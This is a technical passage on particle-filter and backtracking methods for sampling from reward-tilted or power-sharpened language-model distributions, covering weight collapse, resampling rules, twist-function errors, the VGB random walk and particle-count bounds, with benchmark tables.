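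Only the ratios between particles' weights matter, so the harm comes from differences in weight that the evidence doesn't justify, not from the general overestimate. These differences depend on how the sampler turns scores into weights. Giannone and colleagues describe the weights as proportional to the exponential of the score. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another, and the ESS can't fall below 79% of N in one step. The collapse they observed therefore implies a steeper conversion, or weights that build up over several steps. For example, converting scores to odds would turn 0.9 and 0.99 into weights of 9 and 99.

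On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with the ESS. This correlation is weak evidence that collapse causes errors, because easy problems could also produce it. If every partial solution to an easy problem is sound, the scores are similar, the ESS is high and the answer is right. Giannone and colleagues ran a better test by changing the resampling rule, using a method they call entropic particle filtering.

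During the first half of a solution, the method flattens the resampling probabilities whenever the ESS falls to N/2 or below. The flattening is stronger when the ESS is lower, and it weakens as the solution progresses. This gives low-scoring particles more time for their scores to improve. An optional look-ahead generates one further step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score, and discards the step.

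The table compares the method, without look-ahead, to an ordinary particle filter on 128 problems from each of four sets. It shows the percentage solved by two Qwen2.5 models.

| Model and filter | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepMath | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ordinary | 93.75 | 60.15 | 22.65 | 8.59 |
| 1.5B, entropic | 93.75 | 66.42 | 25.00 | 10.15 |
| 7B, ordinary | 96.20 | 70.31 | 34.37 | 10.15 |
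| 7B, entropic | 95.80 | 71.09 | 35.93 | 10.93 |

The smaller model solved eight more problems on MATH500, and the other gains were between one and three problems. On GSM8K, the smaller model's score didn't change and the larger model did slightly worse.

On the harder AIME problems, the entropic filter had the higher average over budgets of 2 to 32 particles in six of eight comparisons. Look-ahead raised the average further in all four comparisons that included it. Giannone and colleagues describe the advantage as greatest with few particles, but in all eight AIME comparisons the gain was larger when the average gave more weight to large budgets. With 32 particles on AIME 2024, the entropic filter took 37% longer than the ordinary one, and 53% longer with look-ahead.

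### Power sampling, a case without a learned twist

Collapse doesn't require a faulty reward model. Power sampling uses only the base model's own probabilities, with the target

σ(x) ∝ p(x)^α, where α > 1

The potential is therefore φ(x) = p(x)^(α−1). Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, apply the same formula to prefixes and use ψ(s) = p(s)^(α−1) as the twist function. This needs no training, since the model has already computed p(s). The twist-induced proposal and its incremental weight are then

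q(a | s) = p(a | s)^α / Σ_b p(b | s)^α and w = Σ_b p(b | s)^α

The proposal is ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α. As with every twist-induced proposal, the weight is the same whichever token it draws.

The weight does depend on the prefix, however. With α = 4 and two possible next tokens, the weight is 0.66 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.125 if both are 0.5. Each time a particle reaches a point where two continuations are equally likely, it therefore loses a factor of about five relative to a more confident one. A solution that reaches such a choice between two approaches loses this weight even if it continues with the correct one.

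To slow the collapse, Azizi and colleagues raise the exponent gradually from 1 to α during the first 100 tokens. At each increase, they multiply a particle's weight by p(s) raised to the size of the increase. These factors add up to the full exponent, so the final target stays the same. They tested different lengths for this ramp with 64 particles and Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Length of ramp | ESS after 64 tokens | Distinct parents per resampling | MATH500 |
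|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10 | 74.0% |
| 100 tokens | 27.5 | 14 | 76.2% |
| 400 tokens | 48.0 | 21 | 75.4% |

Under the log-normal approximation, an ESS of 14.5 after 64 tokens corresponds to a variance of 0.023 per token. This is lower than the 0.1 in the earlier example, but it would still reduce the ESS to 1% of N after 200 tokens. The longest ramp preserved the most parents but did not give the best accuracy. Azizi and colleagues suggest that with this ramp the weights carry too little information early on, and particles get stuck in poor strategies before resampling can redirect them.

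The main comparison used α = 4 and 64 particles. Metropolis–Hastings, the earlier method for the same target, repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and accepts or rejects each change. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and the time taken on MATH500 relative to ordinary sampling.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA | HumanEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 60.7% | 21.7% | 64.0% | 1.0 |
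| Low temperature only | 62.8% | 77.0% | 29.3% | 72.0% | 1.2 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 84.5% | 31.8% | 76.2% | 28.3 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 84.8% | 33.3% | 78.1% | 1.6 |

Power-SMC reaches the accuracy of Metropolis–Hastings in much less time because its 64 particles run in parallel. Across four models and four benchmarks, it took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 10 to 43 times as long. More than half of the improvement on MATH500 came from the low temperature alone, which needs only one particle.

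On much longer solutions, the method was less accurate than ordinary sampling. Wang and colleagues ran it with 16 particles on the AIME problems, using three reasoning models and up to 16,384 tokens per solution. Accuracy fell from 59.4% to 48.9% for one model, from 55.6% to 47.2% for another and from 39.4% to 34.4% for the third. Collapse is a likely cause but probably not the only one, since low-temperature sampling with a single text also scored below ordinary sampling for all three models.

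The exponent α applies to the probability of the whole text, so its effect grows with length. If two long solutions differ by 300 in log probability, even α = 1.01 multiplies the base model's odds in favor of the more probable one by e³, or about 20. Some of the lost diversity therefore comes from the target distribution itself, and even a perfect sampler would lose it.

### Which repairs keep the target

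The proof that Ẑ is right on average suggests a test for any new resampling rule. The rule keeps the target if each particle's expected number of copies, multiplied by the weight of each copy, equals the particle's old weight. For example, in the toy model with ten particles, nine start with A and have weight 0.1 each, and one starts with B and has weight 0.9. B holds half the total weight, so it should still hold half on average after resampling.

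| Resampling rule | Expected copies of B | Weight of a B copy relative to an A copy | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Flattened (square root), then equal weights | 2.5 | 1 | 25% |
| Flattened (square root), leftover weight kept | 2.5 | 3 | about 50% |
| Chopthin | 2.6 | about 3 | 50% on average |

Systematic resampling passes the test, but it replaces four of the nine A particles with copies of B.

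Resampling only when the ESS falls below a threshold also preserves the target distribution, and it avoids needless loss of diversity. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 76.2% with the usual threshold of half of N, 75.2% with resampling at every check (every 64 tokens), and 72.6% with no resampling.

Flattened, or tempered, weights preserve the target σ only if the sampler keeps the part of the weight that it didn't use for resampling. In the example, it resamples in proportion to the square root of the weight, so each survivor should carry the other square root forward. Neither the entropic particle filtering update that Giannone and colleagues describe nor their look-ahead includes this correction. The method is therefore a search heuristic, and its benchmark gains don't measure how close it gets to σ.

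Chopthin, a resampling rule from 2016, keeps the target while disturbing the set less. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, introduced it to language models. Instead of making all weights equal, it only limits the ratio between the largest and the smallest, here to 5.83. For a large N, this guarantees an ESS of nearly half of N. The rule first finds a threshold weight at which the expected number of survivors is N, and then treats particles according to their weight:

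- A particle below the threshold survives with probability equal to its weight divided by the threshold. If it survives, it gets the threshold weight.
- A particle somewhat above the threshold passes through as a single copy.
- A much heavier particle splits into several copies that share its weight.

A small correction to the heavier particles' weights keeps the total weight constant. In the toy example, either seven of the nine A particles survive and B splits into three copies, or eight survive and B splits into two. The ESS rises from 3.6 to between 7 and 8. Systematic resampling raises it to 10 but keeps only five A particles.

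Ahmadi and colleagues compared chopthin with systematic resampling for power sampling with 32 particles and α = 2, on three models and five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, chopthin raised the average number of distinct final texts from 13.0 to 15.2. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, its final set contained a correct answer more often. But when the sampler returned one text drawn by weight, as sampling from σ requires, chopthin was better in seven combinations, worse in six and equal in two. The extra texts it preserves tend to have low weights, so the final draw seldom picks them.

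The paper's full method replaces that draw with a vote. It merges identical texts, groups equivalent answers and returns the answer that appears in the most distinct texts. The method matched or beat Power-SMC in 14 of 15 combinations, by up to 10.6 points, but the returned answer is no longer a sample from σ. The vote also helped under systematic resampling in most cases, so chopthin doesn't account for the whole improvement.

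Wang and colleagues change the target distribution because, they argue, sharpening whole texts can favour the wrong answer. Suppose three solutions with probability 0.2 each lead to answer a, and one solution with probability 0.4 leads to answer b. Under the base model, a is more likely than b, by 0.6 to 0.4. Squaring the probability of each solution gives a total of 0.12 for a and 0.16 for b, so b becomes more likely. Their method, decoupled marginal sharpening, sharpens the reasoning only slightly, averages the probability of each answer over the reasoning paths, and sharpens that average more strongly. It had the highest mean accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. This result supports changing the target, but it doesn't show that the method samples the original target better.

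On AIME they also split the 16 particles into eight "islands" of two and resampled only within each island. At least eight founders then survive, and accuracy with Qwen3-8B rose from 74.6% to 76.8%. But every island gets the same total weight, so the bias of a two-particle run remains. In the toy model, A's share would stay at 83% with any number of islands. Weighting each island by its own Ẑ would remove this bias as the number of islands grows. On the same problems, sharpening only the answers gave 76.9%. All reasoning weights are then equal and the paths are independent, so the islands recovered the accuracy lost by sharpening the reasoning but did no better than leaving it unsharpened.

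Another repair rescales the scores before they become weights. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) use no reward model. They favour particles whose recent tokens had low entropy, meaning the model was confident about them. These scores can vary so widely that one particle gets almost all the weight. Their intrinsic particle filter therefore subtracts the current set's average from each score and divides the result by the set's standard deviation.

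Rescaling the scores limits collapse, but the same text now gets a different weight depending on which other texts are in the set, so the weights don't correspond to any fixed potential. Rescaling also magnifies small differences. If the scores are roughly normal, the expected ESS is about exp(−1) × N, or 37% of N, whether the particles differ a lot or hardly at all. On hard AIME problems, the filter raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points over independent sampling. This supports the filter as a search method but doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed.

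Adding particles brings the output closer to the target distribution without changing the target, but the gains can be modest. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) ran Power-SMC on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose from 74.8% with 8 particles to 75.8% with 32 and 77.2% with 64. Nearly all of the improvement came from problems where the model spread its probability over many different solutions.

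They also found that agreement among the particles is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. They measured the chance that a correctly answered problem shows more agreement than a wrongly answered one, where guessing would give 50%. On MATH500, the figure was 55% to 70% for four models, compared with 80% to 86% for the log probability of the returned text. They attribute this to shared ancestry, since particles with the same opening tend to repeat the same mistake. The sharpness of the target also affected the results. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 32 particles gave an average of 1.3 distinct answers per problem with a sharper target (α = 4) and 2.1 with a flatter one (α = 1.5). At α = 1.5, agreement predicted correctness 83% of the time.

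## How errors in the twist function build up

A learned twist function ψ is never exact, and how much its errors matter depends on how a program uses it. SMC uses ψ to propose tokens and to weight particles, and the weights can later cancel the errors. Many simpler systems use guided decoding, which draws each token from the twist-induced proposal, q(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)ψ(sa), and returns the text without computing weights.

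### What the weights correct

If the twist function in the toy model is right for B but sets ψ(A) to 0.3 instead of 0.1, guided decoding picks A 75% of the time instead of the target 50%. Drawing a million texts this way doesn't correct the error, because the proportion with A converges to 75%.

SMC proposes A just as often, but the next incremental weight is 1/3 after A and 1 after B. On average, texts that start with A carry 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 units of weight, and those that start with B carry 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The two shares are equal, as they should be, because the second weight divides by the same inflated ψ(A) that made A more likely at the first token.

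This balance holds only on average, so with few particles the returned text is still biased:

| Particles | Guided decoding picks A | SMC returns A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% |
| 10 | 75% | 53% |
| 100 | 75% | 50.3% |

The estimate of Z, by contrast, stays unbiased whatever the intermediate twists are, as Zhao and colleagues stress, as long as ψ is positive wherever the target has probability. With two particles, Ẑ is 0.12 if both start with A (56.25% of runs), 0.24 if one does (37.5%) and 0.36 if neither does (6.25%), which averages to 0.18. An unbiased Ẑ therefore doesn't show that the twist function is good. The error in ψ(A) makes Ẑ vary between runs, whereas Ẑ would be the same in every run if the proposal used the exact twist.

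### Two errors that the weights cannot repair

Now suppose ψ(A) is correct but ψ(B) is zero. No particle that starts with B survives, whichever proposal the sampler uses. With the twist-induced proposal, every particle starts with A and all weights are equal, so the effective sample size is N. Every run gives Ẑ = 0.09, which is half the true value.

Raising ψ(B) to 0.01 makes the sampler correct in the limit of infinitely many particles, but a run with ten particles still misses B about 90% of the time.

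A twist function can have a zero of this kind and still have a very small average error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes T random bits and only one particular string is acceptable. For any prefix in the first half of the text, ψ⋆ is at most 2^(−T/2), or about one in a million when T = 40. A twist function that is zero throughout the first half and exact afterwards is never wrong by more than that, yet when T = 40 it gives no guidance for the first 20 bits. Ordinary regression controls the difference between ψ and ψ⋆, but sampling depends on the ratio ψ/ψ⋆.

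The other irreparable error is in the final score. If the program uses a faulty score φ̂ instead of φ, SMC converges to the distribution proportional to p(x)φ̂(x). In the toy model, if the scorer gives valid texts starting with B a score of 0.5 instead of 1, A's share rises from one half to two thirds. Adding particles only brings the output closer to two thirds.

Rohatgi and colleagues note that if φ̂ is always within a factor κ of φ, each text's probability ends up within a factor κ² of its correct value. A stronger tilt magnifies the error. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers raising a verifier's score to a power α, which multiplies any error in the logarithm of the score by α. If the original error is at most 0.1, a text's probability can be off by a factor of up to 1.2 at α = 1 and 7.4 at α = 10. Neither bound applies when a safety classifier passes a text it should reject,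 because φ̂/φ is then infinite.

### A small bias toward one token

For the rest of this discussion, suppose that the final score is exact and that ψ is never far from ψ⋆. Guided decoding can still fail on long texts. In the first of two examples by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and the constraint forbids c. Each of the remaining T − t tokens avoids c with probability 2/3, so

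ψ⋆(s) = (2/3)^(T−t)

for a prefix of t tokens without a c. Under the target σ, every token is a or b with equal probability. Let ψ equal ψ⋆ except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last token is a. Guided decoding then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε).

With ε = 0.1, the probability of an a is 52.4%. For a single token, the total variation distance from the target is only 0.024. But every token is biased toward a, so the expected excess of a's grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation of their number grows only with √T. A text of 400 tokens contains about 209.5 a's on average instead of 200, with a standard deviation of 10.

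| Length | Expected excess of a | Standard deviation | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 95 | 32 | 0.87 |

Guided decoding would need an ε well below 1/√T to stay close to σ. With larger errors, it almost never samples from whole regions of the target. When ε = 1, for example, the sampler picks "a" two thirds of the time. At least half of the target's probability lies on texts with at most 200 a's out of 400, and guided decoding gives each of these texts less than one ten-billionth of its correct probability.

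SMC can correct the milder case with little extra computation. It divides a particle's weight by 1.1 for each *a* the particle contains, which offsets the excess. With ε = 0.1 and no resampling, the effective sample size after 400 tokens is about 40% of N. After 4,000 tokens it would be about 0.01%, so resampling becomes necessary.

Rohatgi and colleagues also ran this task with a trained twist function instead of the artificial one. They used texts of 5 to 10 tokens, short enough to measure the KL divergence from the target σ directly. Guided decoding was further from σ than their own method, VGB, which can delete tokens. The gap widened as the texts got longer.

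### A twist that arrives one token late

In the second example, the base model writes random bits and the potential is e raised to the number of 1s. Under σ, each bit is therefore 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. The twist function gives the exact value for the prefix without its last token:

ψ(s₁ … s_t) = ψ⋆(s₁ … s_t₋₁)

The twist function ψ is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives both possible next bits the same score, so guided decoding samples from the unmodified base model. In a text of 400 bits, it writes 200 ones on average, while the target average is 292, more than ten standard deviations away. KL(q‖σ) is 0.12 per bit, or 48 for the whole text.

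The missing information arrives one step later. In SMC, the next incremental weight is 1.46 if the last bit was a 1 and 0.54 if it was a 0, so resampling can still favour the right prefixes. Guided decoding, however, cannot revise a bit it has already written.

Such delays are plausible in learned twist functions, since a finished sentence or calculation is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task around this difference, using random bits in blocks of four or five. The base model sets the last bit of each block to the parity of the others, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The constraint requires this last bit to be 0, so the bit before it decides whether the block is valid. A network that judges the block at that point must compute a parity, which gradient descent learns slowly, while one that judges it a token later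 only has to read the last bit.

For part of training, the network scored finished blocks well but not the position before. At that stage, guided decoding gets each block right half the time, so it gets ten blocks in a row right about once in 1,000 tries.

### Why some wrong twists do not amplify error

Both twist functions violate the one-step recursion, which requires ψ(s) to equal the average of ψ(sa) over the base model's next tokens. In the example with a and b, that average is always 1.05 × ψ⋆(s), while ψ(s) is either 1.1 or 1.0 times ψ⋆(s), so each token introduces a new discrepancy.

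A twist function that satisfies the recursion everywhere is the optimal twist for some potential φ̃, though perhaps not for the desired φ. Because the intermediate values of an optimal twist cancel along a text, guided decoding samples exactly from the target for φ̃. The only remaining error is the difference between φ̃ and φ on the finished text, which enters once.

To compare with the earlier example, suppose φ̃ is 10% too high for texts that end in a. The exact twist for φ̃ has the same value for a and b at every token except the last. The expected number of a's in 400 tokens is therefore 200.02, and the total variation distance is 0.024 at any length.

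Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If ψ is within a factor κ of ψ⋆ everywhere, guided decoding is within total variation distance T√(2 log κ) of σ. If ψ also satisfies the recursion, the factor T disappears. With κ = 1.001, the second bound is 0.045 at any length, while the first exceeds 1, the maximum possible distance, from 23 tokens onward.

One way to get such a twist function is to fine-tune a copy of the model, take the ratio of its probability to the base model's for each token, and multiply these ratios together. The recursion then holds automatically, because the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities sum to one. Guided decoding with this twist is the same as sampling from the fine-tuned model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit value functions guided individual tokens better than separately trained ones in earlier experiments,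 although the implicit ones may be harder to learn. A network trained by regression to predict the final potential is not guaranteed to satisfy the recursion.

### VGB, a random walk that can delete tokens

For twist functions that do not satisfy it, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It works on a single text. At each step it stays put with probability one half, which the convergence proof needs. Otherwise it chooses one of the following moves with probability proportional to the stated weight:

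- delete the last token of the current text s, with weight ψ(s);
- append the token a, with weight p(a | s)ψ(sa).

An empty text allows only appending, and a complete text allows only deletion. The append weights are the same as in guided decoding, so the only difference is the option to delete.

If ψ is exact, the append weights add up to ψ(s), and the walk is equally likely to go forward or back from any unfinished text except the empty one. If ψ(s) exceeds that sum, the walk is more likely to go back. In the toy model with ψ(A) = 0.3, it goes back from A with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% and from B with probability 50%. With the delayed twist, a move deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%.

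To see why this gives the right proportions, multiply all the weights at a text s by p(s). Appending a to s then has weight p(sa)ψ(sa), and deleting a from sa has the same weight. Suppose the walk visits each text in proportion to the sum of its scaled weights. It then crosses between s and sa equally often in both directions, so these proportions never change. They are the walk's stationary distribution, toward which it converges. A complete text x has only one move, deletion, with scaled weight p(x)φ(x). Complete texts therefore appear in the proportions of σ, whatever positive values ψ gives to unfinished ones. In the toy model the long-run shares are:

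| Text | Scaled weights | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.27 + 0.09 | 1/3 |
| A | 0.27 + 0.09 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.09 + 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Valid text starting with A | 0.09 | 1/12 |
| Valid text starting with B | 0.09 | 1/12 |

The wrong ψ(A) makes the walk spend twice as long at A as at B, but the walk produces the two kinds of finished text equally often.

The method generalises a walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for drawing random solutions to problems such as satisfying a logical formula. Their walk used approximate counts of the solutions that extend a partial assignment. These counts correspond to ψ when the base model is uniform. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats VGB as a special case of a broader family of walks that can rewind.

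### What VGB assumes and costs

The main guarantee assumes that φ is exact for complete texts and that ψ is within a factor 1 + ε of ψ⋆ at every prefix. After a number of steps proportional to

T² · (1 + ε)⁴

up to logarithmic factors, the walk is close to its stationary distribution. The T² is typical of a walk that drifts back and forth over a distance T. The text at that point may be unfinished, in which case the program starts again. The chance that it is complete is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), so the total cost grows roughly as T³, which a longer wait at complete texts reduces to T². For 400 tokens, T² is 160,000 steps, compared with 400 for guided decoding. But ε no longer has to shrink as texts get longer, and increasing the number of steps brings the output as close to σ as desired.

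Golowich and colleagues later proved a comparable guarantee for SMC, whose running time grows only in proportion to T because its particles run in parallel. They also showed that a run of VGB can be matched step by step with a run of a certain particle filter, so the two methods are closely related.

A bound that holds at every prefix is hard to achieve with a neural network, so Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that assumes only that ψ/ψ⋆ and ψ⋆/ψ are each at most 1 + ε on average over prefixes from σ. Under this assumption, VGB gives most of the texts in the target at least a fraction of order 1/T of their correct probability. The proof needs about T⁵ steps, or 10¹³ for 400 tokens, so it rules out exponential failure but does not give a practical number of steps.

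The error must be averaged over σ, but training usually measures it on texts from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small error on those texts does not guarantee accurate sampling. In their example, the base model writes random bits, a text scores above zero only if its first half is all zeros, and one secret second half holds half of the target's probability. The twist function is exact up to the midpoint but contains no information about the secret half. For T = 40, ψ⋆/ψ averages at most about 1.000001 over base-model texts, because they almost never begin with 20 zeros. Yet a sampler that relies on ψ can find the secret half only by chance.

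### Results on brackets and Python tests

The experiments use a simpler version of VGB that returns the first complete text it reaches. This saves time, but the output no longer has the exact proportions. In the toy model with ψ(A) = 0.3, it would return a text starting with A 60% of the time, which is closer to the correct 50% than guided decoding's 75%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can bias the output.

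For their main test, they trained a small Transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round, and then had it complete an opening of 16 round brackets, which is rare in the training data. Only 2.8% of its completions were correct. The twist function was a small network trained on 10,000 completions. Each method generated 3,000 completions without access to the true correctness check. Block best-of-N draws several candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the one with the highest ψ and repeats.

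| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guided decoding | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was much more accurate than guided decoding and kept the variety that best-of-N lost. The version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, needed a fifth as many steps.

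Rohatgi and colleagues then measured how closely the outputs followed σ. They used 12 unusual openings, gave the samplers the true check for the last token, and compared the positions of opening brackets with those in exact samples. VGB had a lower error than guided decoding on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. Adding momentum made VGB faster but raised its error to about the level of guided decoding, which removed most of the gain in fidelity.

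On these 12 openings, VGB took 416 steps per correct string on average and plain rejection sampling took 604, but VGB was still biased, while rejection sampling follows σ exactly. Rejection sampling also took fewer steps on two of the openings. VGB should compare better on rarer constraints, since the number of steps rejection sampling needs grows as 1/Z. The experiments did not include SMC, so we can't tell from them whether deleting tokens works better than resampling for the same amount of computation.

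VGB's advantage was smaller on Python. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, had to write a valid test case for a function that appends an item to a list. Both samplers used the true check at the end, so every output counted was valid. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for guided decoding. The samplers showed no clear difference in the mix of data types, and their shares of distinct test cases were almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for guided decoding.

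VGB's advantage over guided decoding also depended on the twist network's inputs. VGB produced valid tests more often when the network received its normal input, the average of the base model's internal states over the whole partial text. That advantage disappeared when the network received only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that this state mostly reflects recent tokens, in which case it may contain little information about an earlier mistake.

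VGB can also run without a trained twist function. To generate sentences that avoid the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues set ψ(s) = α^(T−t) for prefixes that obey the rule and zero for the rest, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Guided decoding with this ψ is ordinary masking. In VGB, a move deletes the last token with probability α/(α + m(s)), where m(s) is the probability that the base model gives to permitted next tokens. The walk therefore tends to delete tokens when m(s) is small, which masking cannot do. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking over a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability.

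## How many particles are enough, and whether accurate sampling gives better answers

When the twist function is wrong by a constant factor, guided decoding can fail on long texts, but SMC recovers if it has enough particles. In March 2026, Golowich and colleagues derived a number of particles that is always enough, which depends on the length of the text and on two quantities, one for the proposal and one for the twist function.

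### Coverage and twist error

The quantity for the proposal is action-level coverage, the largest ratio between the target's and the base model's probability of a next step:

C = max σ(a | s) / p(a | s) = max ψ⋆(sa) / ψ⋆(s)

The maximum runs over all prefixes s and next tokens a. In the toy model, C is 10, because after A the base model gives valid tokens a probability of 0.1 and the target gives them a probability of 1. The ratio for choosing B as the first token is only 5.

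The quantity for the twist function compares two distributions over prefixes of t tokens. Write σₜ for the openings of target texts and πₜ for the intermediate target, which is proportional to p(s)ψ(s). The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ²(σₜ‖πₜ) = E_σ[ψ/ψ⋆] · E_σ[ψ⋆/ψ] − 1

where both averages run over prefixes of target texts. If ψ(A) is 0.3 instead of 0.1 in the toy model, the averages are 2 and 2/3, and the twist error is 1/3.

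For SMC with the base model as proposal and resampling at every step, Golowich and colleagues prove that the distribution of the returned text satisfies

TV ≤ √(C/N) · (T + Σₜ √χ²(σₜ‖πₜ))

with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1. Rohatgi and colleagues assumed a bound on the same two averages for their weaker guarantee on VGB. Under that assumption, SMC comes close to the whole of σ if N is large enough.

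### Where the terms come from

The returned text is biased because a user weights every run equally instead of by its Ẑ. It follows from this that the error is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z. In the toy model with two particles, this bound is 0.36 and the true error is 0.33.

To track how Ẑ deviates from Z, we multiply the running estimate after t tokens by the particles' weighted average of ψ⋆/ψ. This product starts at Z and ends at Ẑ, and its expected value never changes. The final error is therefore a sum of T random jumps, which is where the factor T comes from.

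Each jump is the sampling error in an average over N particles, so it shrinks like 1/√N. The quantity averaged is

ψ⋆(sa)/ψ(s) = [ψ⋆(sa)/ψ⋆(s)] · [ψ⋆(s)/ψ(s)]

The first factor is at most C, and the spread of the second gives the chi-squared term.

### Two million particles

For a text of 100 tokens, a coverage of 2 and an exact twist, the bound on total variation distance is 100 · √(2/N), which falls to 0.1 at N = 2,000,000 particles. With a twist error of 1/3 at every length, reaching 0.1 takes about 4.9 million particles. Experiments typically use about 32. At that number the bound is 25 even with an exact twist, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

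Even so, 32 particles may be enough, because the bound gives a number that suffices for every base model, target and twist function with the stated C and χ², including the least favourable ones. For an exact twist, a sharper calculation from the same starting point shows that the variance of Ẑ/Z is at most (1 + (C − 1)/N)^T − 1, so about 2,550 particles guarantee an error of 0.1.

Golowich and colleagues could not use this shortcut in general, because the variance can grow exponentially with the text's length when the twist function is wrong. In their counterexample, the first token decides the whole text, and one choice has probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is half the length. For that choice, ψ doubles with each token up to the middle and then halves with each token after it. The twist error never exceeds 2, yet the variance of the running estimate reaches at least (2ⁿ − 2)/N, or about 10¹⁵/N for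 100 tokens. Nearly all of this variance comes from runs so rare that they hardly affect the output. Averaging |Ẑ − Z| instead of its square avoids the problem, but the required number of particles then grows with T² instead of T. They leave open which growth rate is correct.

In language models, the assumption about C is the harder one to meet. If the target needs a token that the base model gives a probability of 0.001, C may be as high as 1,000. The authors call the worst-case coverage in their own experiments extremely large and essentially impossible to compute. A second version of their theorem allows rare failures of both assumptions. It ignores prefixes where the ratio σₜ/πₜ exceeds a chosen limit and adds their probability under σ to the error. The theorem then holds even if the chi-squared divergence is infinite, but using more particles does not remove the added error.

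*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* starts from the one-step recursion instead. If ψ violates it by at most order 1/T at every step, the computation SMC needs grows only polynomially with T. With larger violations, some problems take exponential time. Errors of 1/T can compound over T steps to a factor of at most e, about 2.7, while errors of 10% can compound over 100 steps to a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 14,000. Golowich and colleagues' condition is more lenient in one respect, since it allows large one-step errors as long as they don't compound.

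### Why an exact twist still needs many particles

Other results give a number of particles below which SMC must fail on some problem. Suppose the base model writes random bits and each 1 doubles the potential, so that under σ a bit is 1 with probability 2/3. Suppose also that the twist function is exact and the base model is the proposal. Golowich and colleagues show that each bit of the returned text is then independently 1 with probability about 2/3 − 0.148/N.

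With 32 particles, each bit is 1 with probability 0.662. The total variation distance from σ is about 0.04 over 100 bits and about 0.38 over 10,000 bits. As with the small bias toward one token in guided decoding, the shortfall in the number of 1s outgrows the natural variation on long texts, so N must grow at least like √T to keep the error fixed. The general bound can be very loose. At 100 tokens, it requires more than a million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1, while 32 particles achieve about 0.04 in this example.

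Guided decoding would be exact in this case with a single text. SMC does worse because it divides each particle's weight by the total weight of the set. A run that draws many 1s has a large total, so each 1 gets a smaller share of the weight.

### Rejection sampling at every step

The modified algorithm SMC-RS, for SMC with rejection sampling, removes this interference. To build the next set of particles, it repeats the following steps until it has N of them:

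1. Pick a particle s at random from the current set.
2. Draw a next token a from the base model.
3. Keep the extended text sa with probability ψ(sa) / (η · ψ(s)).

The constant η must be at least as large as any ratio ψ(sa)/ψ(s). With the exact twist in the toy model, η is 10. The sampler keeps A with probability 0.056 and B with probability 0.5. Since the base model proposes A nine times as often, A and B are equally common among the draws it keeps. It keeps one draw in ten on average, and a single particle gives an exact sample.

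The error bound loses both the coverage and the bare factor T:

TV ≤ (1/√N) · Σₜ √χ²(σₜ‖πₜ)

With a chi-squared error of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, about 10,000 particles guarantee an error of 0.1, compared with 2.4 million for standard SMC at C = 2. Poor coverage still adds computation, because the expected number of draws is N · T · η.

Golowich and colleagues also put rejection sampling around the whole algorithm. At the end of a run, the program returns its text with a probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. This corrects for the equal weighting of runs. If ψ is within a constant factor of ψ⋆ at every prefix, the number of particles grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, rather than with its square as in the standard bound.

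### Learnable Chernoff baselines

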